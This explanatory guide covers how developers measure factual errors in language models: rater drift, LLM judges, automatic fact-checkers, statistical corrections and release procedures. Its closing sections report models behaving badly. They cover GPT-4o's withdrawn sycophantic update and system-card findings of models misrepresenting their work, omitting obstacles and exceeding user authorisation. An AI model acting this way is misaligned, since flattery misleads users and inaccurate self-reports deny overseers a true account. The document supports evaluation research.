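| | Old raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 54 of 60 (90%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Wrong answers approved | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Total approved | 62 | 69 |

Four of the 7 extra approvals go to wrong answers. The developer can see this only if it already knows which answers are right.

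The remaining rise from 69% to 70% is weak evidence that the candidate is better. With 1,000 answers from each model, the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points either way. Accuracy could even have fallen. If the new raters still approve 95% of right answers but also approve 40% of the candidate's wrong ones, an approval rate of 70% means only about 55% of its answers are right.

### What changes a rater's verdict

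Even the same pool of raters can change over time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, after the pool had more practice. Some of that gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

The tools raters use also affect their accuracy. Showing them an AI fact-checker's search results and evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% on sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. Adding its reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate when the verdict was right and less accurate when it was wrong. By the later round, showing raters everything, including how confident the fact-checker was, made them less accurate overall.

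Expertise is hard to judge from a recruitment form. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people interpreted uses of the word "they". Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, other crowdworkers 69.0%, and locally recruited students 80.8%.

Small changes to the raters' job can also affect how often they approve answers. Raters who must check that an answer is complete as well as accurate will reject more answers. Those who have less time, or who earn a fixed sum per answer, have less reason to look up a doubtful claim. People working in a second language may miss an error that depends on a single word.

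Users who press a feedback button are also raters, and they are self-selected. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, but only 5% of satisfied users press the button, compared with 10% of dissatisfied users. Recorded approval is then 54%. If a redesigned button gets 10% of each group to respond, recorded approval rises to 70% even though the answers haven't changed.

### Having both cohorts judge both models

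Subtracting 7 points for the change of raters assumes that the new cohort is more generous than the old one by the same amount for both models. To check this, the developer needs a *crossed design*, in which both cohorts judge both models. The table shows two possible values for the missing figure, the old cohort's approval of the candidate.

| | Current model | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
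| New raters | 69% | 70% | +1 |
| Old raters, if the assumption holds | 62% | 63% | +1 |
| Old raters, if it fails | 62% | 56% | −6 |

If the old raters approve only 56%, the cohorts disagree about which model is better, and the developer can't attribute a fixed number of points to the model. This could happen if the candidate invents more quotations and the old raters had time to look them up. The developer would then have to check the disputed answers. The old raters should also judge the current model again, because their standards may have changed since spring.

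*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) gives evidence of how far the assumption can fail. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between six models' answers, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. General leniency can't explain these shifts, because raters choose between two models' answers and can't favor both. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, well above the candidate's one-point gain in the example.

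*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals written by teams with and without AI, used a crossed design, in which each of four raters scored every submission. The harshest rater gave an average score of 3.05 and the most generous gave 5.36, but these differences cancelled out in comparisons between teams. One rater's scores showed little difference between teams with and without AI, which averaging the raters would have hidden.

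### Training labels and evaluation verdicts

A new cohort of raters changes only the measurement if it just evaluates the candidate. But if the cohort labels the reward model's training data, the reward model learns different preferences, and the candidate trained on it behaves differently.

A developer might change the training and evaluation cohorts at the same time. The candidate would then have learned the preferences of people like its new evaluators, while the current model learned those of the old cohort. The new raters would probably favour the candidate for that reason alone, so the change would not affect both models equally. Keeping the evaluation cohort fixed while changing the training cohort avoids this problem.

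Cohorts differ much more in their individual labels than in their averages. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha suspects that these differences affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels, but did not train any to test this. A reward model also averages over many labels, so the effect should be largest where the groups consistently disagree about a type of answer.

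### Experts also miss errors

Experts' accuracy in judging facts depends heavily on the checking procedure. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly.

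The researchers then changed the task. An AI fact-checker challenged existing labels with evidence, and the experts decided whether to accept each challenge. Over four rounds with increasingly capable fact-checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The experts' earlier accuracy of 60.8% was lower than the crowdworkers' 75.1% on Gemini's sentences, but the research claims were much harder to check, so the comparison is weak evidence of who is better at checking facts.

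Careful raters often disagree about facts. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts' agreement on whether claims were factual was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. More senior experts then settled the disputed labels. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that two graduate students agreed on 73% of 200 factual claims.

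### Routine safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to mix a fixed set of answers with known verdicts, unmarked, into every batch. If raters accepted 10 of the set's 50 wrong answers last time and accept 20 now, they have become easier to fool, regardless of which model is being tested. The set should include persuasive errors, because easy items only test whether raters are paying attention. Hosking and colleagues inserted answers to the wrong question, and raters scored them lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time, but crowdworkers in the same study were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers.

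The developer should also assign answers to raters at random and put both models' answers in the same batches. Otherwise one model may get the more generous raters, or the tired ones at the end of a shift.

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labeling an argument with its source biases how people judge its logic. But removing the label may not be enough. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared doctors' and a chatbot's advice on medicines, evaluators recognized the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. Its answers were typically more than twice as long as the doctors'. Two versions of a chat model should be harder to tell apart, unless one has a distinctive style. Asking raters to guess which model wrote each answer would show whether the blinding worked.

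Agreement statistics can reveal that raters are guessing or interpreting the instructions differently. Cohen's kappa, a common one for two raters, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17. But a comparison between models can still be useful when κ is low. In *Too Late to Prune*, a similar statistic was close to zero because some raters were much harsher than others, even though they ranked the teams in a moderately similar order.

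### Adjusting for harsh raters

When it isn't practical for everyone to judge everything, a statistical model can estimate how harsh each rater is. In its simplest form, for approval or rejection, the many-facet Rasch model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = model quality − question difficulty − rater severity

where P is the chance that the rater approves the answer. Taking the questions as equally difficult, the left-hand side is 0.49 for the old raters judging the current model, 0.80 for the new raters judging it, and 0.85 for the new raters judging the candidate. The new cohort is therefore 0.31 less severe, and the candidate is 0.05 better. Together, these estimates predict that the old raters would approve 63% of the candidate's answers.

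The data must link the raters, for example through answers that several of them judge. If the old raters judge only the current model and the new raters judge only the candidate, the formula cannot distinguish a better model from more generous raters.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a version for rating scales to 15 trained raters' scores for news summaries. On the raw averages, the best AI system was one trained without human feedback. After the correction, two systems trained with RLHF ranked highest, above even summaries written by people. Harsh raters had given many of the scores for one of these two systems. However, the researchers could not estimate a single model for all the systems, so they fitted one for each, and the corrected scores may not be fully comparable. They call the work a proof of concept.

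The basic formula also assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every answer and at every stage of the job. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that both assumptions can fail. A rater who is strict except when an answer sounds confident would violate the first assumption and could favour a candidate that has learned to sound confident.

### Removing inconsistent raters

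Dropping unreliable raters also changes the cohort, even if nobody new joins. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points.

The detailed results are less dramatic. The 13-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing one would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulations that drew five annotators at a time, so a prompt with ratings near the cut-off of 50 could flip by chance. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11, so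 the 18.6% may include both sets of flips.

The annotators rated harm, not factual accuracy. The researchers classed annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied widely across different prompts on the same theme, so someone who carefully distinguished mild prompts from serious ones could look unreliable. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, but this does not show that their ratings were more correct.

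Showing raters the same item twice is a more direct test of consistency. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeated items catch careless raters but miss anyone who makes the same factual mistake both times.

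### Why more raters may not help

Averaging over more raters removes errors that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that most of them share. If a wrong answer fools 60% of raters, a majority of five will accept it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

In the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time if their errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard. The actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time because many raters misjudged the same sentences. Training on human approval favours these shared mistakes.

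More ratings still make comparisons less noisy, and developers often collect too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are not enough for many common measures.

### A new LLM judge is a new rater

Replacing or updating an LLM judge can shift scores, just as replacing human raters can. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points between judges. The judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the difference.

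Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer judges. Scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Calibrating the judges on essays with human scores cut one false decline from 133 points to 0.1, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays. Averaging repeated grades from one judge made its scores more stable but not more accurate.

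An LLM judge may also agree with one group of people more than another. In Jha's tests, three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Replacing an expert panel with such a judge may therefore shift ratings towards crowdworkers' preferences. Agreement between judges also does not prove that they are right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a kappa of 0.60 between two leading models but only 0.17 between two human raters on the same task, and neither model agreed closely with the human raters.

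Before using a new judge, the developer should have it grade a frozen set of answers that the old judge has already graded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a different response for each result. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, the developer can calibrate the new scores. If the answers' ranking has changed, the new judge has to rescore the old answers too. If the new judge no longer separates good answers from bad ones, the developer should withhold its scores. The developer should also save the old judge's grades, because providers withdraw models. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study.

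## How should factual errors and their power to convince be measured?

Raters cannot count errors they fail to notice, even if the panel is stable and careful. If a candidate's errors become more convincing, raters report fewer of them, and the measured error rate falls even though the candidate is no more accurate. A developer therefore needs two tests with different people. In the first, fact-checkers with sources and plenty of time count the errors. In the second, ordinary raters with little time judge some of the same answers, which shows how many of the errors people believe. Fact-checkers cannot replace the raters in the second test, because an error that a specialist finds in half an hour may fool someone who reads the answer once.

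### Choosing the questions

The prompts should come from real use, since people ask longer and messier questions than most benchmarks contain. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations.

Long conversations are harder to reuse because they already contain the current model's replies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took the opening parts of real conversations with GPT-5.5, had both models write the next reply, and used these replies to predict how often problems such as fabricated facts would occur. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, so the method is better suited to comparing two models than to predicting how often either will fail.

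OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The new model made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones much less often. OpenAI describes these conversations as especially error-prone, not representative. Users flag only the errors they notice, so the test misses the most convincing ones. If most of the flagged answers came from the current model, the comparison also favours the new model, because OpenAI picked conversations where the current model failed.

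A random sample contains few of the questions where errors do the most harm. If 3% of prompts are about medicines, a sample of 1,000 includes about 30. The developer can add several hundred more medicine prompts, report the results for medicines separately, and still give medicines a weight of 3% in the overall average.

### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer is rarely just right or wrong, so fact-checkers judge its claims one at a time. This is slow work. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims from research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim. Developers therefore automate most of it. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, the main tools share a similar procedure:

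1. A language model splits the answer into short claims.
2. Some tools rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "He took office in May 2009" becomes "Jacob Zuma took office in May 2009".
3. The tool looks for evidence, usually through a web search.
4. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

Splitting answers into claims is fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed more context, and the model had missed three. But the extracted claims vary from run to run. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the checker VeriScore twice on the same set of answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

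Finding evidence causes more trouble. FActScore, an early tool, checks a biography against a single Wikipedia page. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore counted this as an error because Flaherty's page does not mention the director. When Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to the subject's Wikipedia article, measured precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the models' ranking changed.

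To save money, some newer tools search only when they are unsure. *EAVer* (2026) has one agent split the answer into claims, rate its confidence in each and group them by subject. The system searches for a group only if the agent's confidence in at least one of its claims is medium or low. The checker may share a common misconception with the model that wrote the answer, and then it will approve the error without searching.

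### How well do automatic checkers agree with people?

The table shows how often five checkers agreed with human labels. Zhao and colleagues tested FActScore, SAFE and their own tool, BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies. Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore on 300 claims, and Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on Factcheck-Bench, an existing set of claims from chatbot answers. The last column comes from Huang and colleagues' experts, who judged claims from AI-written research reports.

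| Checker | Claims from general answers | Claims from research reports |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | Not tested |
| SAFE | 84% | 56% |
| BAFE | 89% | Not tested |
| VeriScore | 84% | 53% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 82% | 83% |

About 60% of the research claims were true, so approving every claim would have been more accurate than using SAFE or VeriScore. Both tools look for a short passage that confirms the claim, but the evidence for a research finding is often spread through a whole paper. DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, at $1.16 per claim. Its 83% accuracy on the research claims may be too high, because Huang and colleagues built it and also used it to challenge the experts' labels before they settled on the final ones. Its 82% on general answers may be too low, since their estimate rose to 93% after they rechecked the claims where it disagreed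 with the labels.

A checker's overall agreement with experts does not show whether its mistakes are approving unsupported claims or rejecting true ones. The published precision and recall imply that VeriScore and DeepFact-Eval each approved between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported research claims. DeepFact-Eval did better overall because it rejected far fewer true claims. GPT-Researcher, another research agent, agreed with the experts on 69% of claims but approved over 70% of the unsupported ones. A developer who wants to find errors should therefore look at the share of unsupported claims a checker approves before looking at its overall agreement.

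On general answers, VeriScore tends to be too strict. Where Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This can skew comparisons between models, because if a candidate includes more obscure but true details, VeriScore may wrongly count many of them as errors.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. The two annotators, both study authors, agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 agreed with people on 75%, and researchers who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than people had. But people judged only the claims that the grader had extracted, so this test could not reveal errors in claims the grader had missed.

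### What to report

Factual precision alone can make a useless model look good. *FactCorrector* (2026) pairs it with a measure of how much an answer contains:

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

where S is the number of claims that the evidence supports and K is a target for that number. With K at 20, an answer with 15 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. A third measure, F1@K, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 69% here.

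Amatya and colleagues retrained one model with five published methods for improving factuality. On biographies, FAITH had the highest precision, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the original model. But its answers averaged 0.6 claims, while the original's averaged 27.6. FAITH also had the lowest F1@K. On a second set of questions, its precision was 10.1% if the researchers counted answers without claims as zero and 78.1% if they left them out.

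None of the five methods gave a substantial improvement, but the test used small training runs on one 8-billion-parameter model, so they may work better at full scale. The choice of evidence, judge and K changed the scores more than any method did, so a developer should keep every checker setting the same for both models.

Recall at K counts any supported claim, however trivial. An answer about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can contain 20 true claims and still leave out the risk of bleeding. To catch omissions, someone has to list what a complete answer must include, preferably before seeing either model's answers. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that far less research has gone into this than into precision, and that checking an answer against a flat list of facts doesn't measure whether they are in the right order.

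The developer should also separate serious errors from minor ones, using a definition it wrote in advance. Otherwise, a wrong middle name and a wrong dose each count as one false claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, reports major errors separately. The last row of the table below is calculated from the others.

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
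|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with a major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Wrong claims per answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

OpenAI compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3. In both cases the newer model made fewer errors by every measure. But gpt-5-main also gave 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so part of its improvement may come from making fewer claims overall. The chart does not show whether users needed the missing claims.

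### When the checker is fooled too

An LLM judge makes mistakes, and a more persuasive model may cause it to make more. Suppose a judge flags 12% of answers as wrong for both the current model and the candidate. It wrongly flags 5% of each model's correct answers. It catches 80% of the current model's errors but only 60% of the candidate's, because the candidate's are more plausible.

The judge's flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

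flag rate = catch rate × error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Corrected for the judge's mistakes, the current model's error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. The candidate's is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 12.7%. The judge flags 12% of answers from each model, but the candidate gives 34 more wrong answers per 1,000.

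Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for a failure rate, as here, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for accuracy.

To use the formula, the developer needs experts to label some answers so that it can estimate the judge's catch and false alarm rates. The experts must check answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise the developer can't estimate how many errors the judge missed. Here the judge would miss about 19 errors per 1,000 answers from the current model and about 51 per 1,000 from the candidate.

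These rates need to be estimated separately for each model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction still works when the labelled answers differ from the ones under test, as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. That assumption fails when the candidate's errors are more persuasive, because the judge misses more of them. If the developer used the current model's 80% catch rate for both models, both would appear to have an error rate of 9.3%.

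The damage can be large in practice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
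| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

On biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge scored it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction made this mistake much worse. The judge approved Gemma's right answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this difference, so when it is small, a slight error in the estimated rates has a large effect on the result.

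On maths, the judge's reliability did not differ clearly between the models, but the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen. A developer therefore has to validate the judge on the candidate's own answers. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when those rates are high or differ widely between models.

Splitting an answer into individual claims may help, because the checker then judges each one without the surrounding headings and confident tone. But a plausible false claim can still get through. Using a judge that played no part in training the candidate is also safer, because training may have favoured errors that the training judge misses.

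### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

The last row of the previous table uses *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labelled sample with automatic predictions on a large unlabelled one. Fiedler uses a refined version called PPI++, which for an error rate is

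estimate = expert error rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on the other answers − judge's flag rate on the expert sample)

Suppose experts check 1,000 of the candidate's answers and find that 12% are wrong. The judge flags 11% of those answers and 12% of 10,000 others. The expert sample was probably a little easier than average, so the estimated error rate should go up. With λ at 0.5, it becomes 12% + 0.5 × 1%, or 12.5%.

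The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. λ is high when the judge is good. If the judge's flags are unrelated to real errors, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is simply the error rate the experts found. In that case the correction formula divides by a very small number, so its estimate can take almost any value.

The next table applies the standard formulas for statistical error to the earlier example, assuming experts check 1,000 answers from each model, the judge grades 10,000 more from each, and the two models' results are independent.

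| Method | Current model | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 9.3% ± 1.8 | 12.7% ± 2.1 | 3.4 ± 2.7 |
| Correction formula | 9.3% ± 2.2 | 12.7% ± 3.2 | 3.4 ± 3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.3% ± 1.4 | 12.7% ± 1.7 | 3.4 ± 2.2 |

With the correction formula, the developer could not rule out that the models are equally accurate. Using only the expert labels would have been better, because the formula uses them to measure the judge's mistakes but ignores how many errors the experts found. Prediction-powered inference uses both pieces of information and gives the same precision as about 50% more expert labels would.

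The expert sample must be a random draw from the same answers that the judge grades. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the two sets differ, so a developer who adds extra medical questions should make a separate estimate for them. The method's 95% interval can also miss the true value. In the biology result, the method correctly found that Gemma was ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8.

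All these methods treat the experts' labels as the truth. Huang and colleagues found that experts are more accurate when they review an AI checker's evidence than when they work alone, but the checker can also mislead them. On the hidden test claims, experts who had been wrong accepted a correct AI verdict 80% of the time, while those who had been right switched to a wrong one about 17% of the time.

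### Testing how convincing the errors are

Once the fact-checkers have found wrong answers from both models, the developer can mix these with right answers and show them to time-limited raters. Without the right answers, raters would soon learn to reject everything. Raters should not know which model wrote an answer, and none should see the same question twice.

How often raters accept right answers also helps to explain the result. If they accept more of the candidate's right answers as well as its wrong ones, its style may be making them more trusting in general, but if the increase is limited to wrong answers, the errors themselves have become harder to spot.

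The two models will fail on different questions, which can distort the comparison. In this invented example, both models answer the same 1,000 prompts.

| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 140 |
| Accepted by raters, on 100 questions both got wrong | 40 | 55 |
| Accepted by raters, on questions only this model got wrong | 20 of 100 | 20 of 40 |
| All wrong answers accepted | 60 | 75 |
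| Rater false positive rate | 30% | 54% |

The overall false positive rate rises by 24 points, but on the questions that both models got wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' study, it rises by 15. The other 9 points come from the change in which questions the models get wrong. The 15-point rise is therefore the better measure of whether the candidate's errors have become more convincing.

That figure leaves out the errors that the candidate fixed and the new ones it made, so it does not measure the total harm. To measure that, the developer needs to count the wrong answers that raters accept per 1,000 prompts. The candidate gives 60 fewer wrong answers than the current model, but raters accept 15 more. If the candidate had given only 100 wrong answers, all on the shared questions, raters would have accepted 55. It would then have misled fewer people than the current model, despite being more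 convincing when wrong.

The models may make different mistakes even when they answer the same questions. Wen and colleagues avoided this on their reading task by giving each question only one wrong choice. For open-ended questions, a developer could ask both models to defend the same false answer. This would measure how persuasive each model can be on request, which may differ from how persuasive its ordinary errors are.

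To measure the difference between the two models to within 5 points, with one rater per answer, a developer needs about 750 questions that both models answer incorrectly. If both fail on one question in ten, the developer must check the answers to about 7,500 questions. An automatic checker can find likely errors cheaply, but the sample will then lack the errors it misses, which may be the most convincing ones. Experts should therefore also search for errors among the answers the checker passed.

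Raters should give their confidence as well as a verdict, because being certain of a falsehood is worse than leaning towards it. The pay scheme affects what they report. For judging programs, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one with full confidence and $2 for "unsure". A rater with no idea could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 more than by honestly answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" and warn that their confidence figures are not true probabilities.

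A developer who wants honest probabilities can use a quadratic rule:

payment = $9 × (1 − (stated probability − outcome)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A rater who thinks the chance is 50% earns $6.75 by reporting 50%, and an average of $4.50 by claiming certainty.

### Measuring what people do next

A person can believe a false claim without acting on it, or look it up before deciding. The most direct test is therefore to give people a real task, such as choosing a phone contract that meets certain needs, and check whether they choose well. The RLHS shopping experiments did this by measuring whether the purchase suited the buyer.

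For a release test, the developer can randomly assign people to use the current model, the candidate model or no assistant. People without an assistant should still have whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The figures below are invented.

| Share of people who decided well | No assistant | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 55% | 74% | 75% |
| Tasks where both models gave wrong advice | 50% | 40% | 25% |

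The candidate is as useful as the current model over all tasks, but when its advice is wrong, only half as many people decide well as would with no assistant. The developer would miss this if it recorded only the overall success rate. Without a no-assistant group, it also could not tell that wrong advice from either model left people worse off.

The test should let people talk to the model, because a single written answer may understate its influence. In political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. These experiments measured opinions, and decisions about a contract or a medicine may respond differently.

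After release, a developer can sometimes observe outcomes directly, such as whether a customer came back with the same problem, or whether a programmer kept the suggested code and its tests still pass a week later. When outcomes take longer to appear, the developer can ask a random sample of users what they decided and how it turned out. Users who never discover that the advice was wrong will still report that it went well, so experts should check the advice behind a sample of the favourable reports.

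## What evidence should a release require?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model had good test results and user ratings, but the company withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

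Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test of ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement, and went ahead because users liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

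OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the failure, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up ratings were part of both the new reward and the A/B test in the release process, so the test was unlikely to expose whatever the reward got wrong. The statement did not report a rise in factual errors, so the case is not direct evidence that a preference reward made a model less accurate.

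At the time, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (false statements) and deception mainly to track progress, not to stop a launch. It promised to treat both as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

### What developers publish about factual errors

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with most major models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a hallucination test on conversations that users had flagged for errors, the same kind of test as for GPT-5.6. Astra made fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The section on hallucinations does not give an error rate that would have stopped the release.

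The card also covers models' false reports about their own work. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra did. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave that out.

Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over this kind of dishonesty. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always accurately disclose its actions and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra, although Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the newer model as more capable on complex tasks.

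In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The two decisions may be consistent, since the later model may have been only slightly worse, but outsiders cannot check this without a published limit.

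Anthropic treats factual errors as part of its alignment assessment, which examines whether a model behaves as intended. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives more detailed results for that model. On a multilingual test of facts, it gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. On questions built on a false assumption, it rejected the assumption 80.0% of the time, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

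A bad result could presumably count against a model even without a stated limit. The formal thresholds that Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* concern dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. He complains that even for biology, Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can also measure errors, as Artificial Analysis did for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but only the developer can make a release depend on the result.

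### A release procedure

A developer who wants factual errors to count in the decision can take these steps in order:

1. Freeze the prompts, the reward model, the raters and the pass marks.
2. Find out how much of the rise in reward comes from refusals, length and style.
3. Count the factual errors and measure how often raters accept them.
4. Repeat the count for the groups of prompts where errors matter most.
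5. Test other checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and other training runs if possible.
6. Release the candidate to a small share of users, with a rule for withdrawing it.

### Freezing the test

Results that are not final can change after they are published. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A few hours later the figure was 2%, and by the next day it was 4.2% again. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

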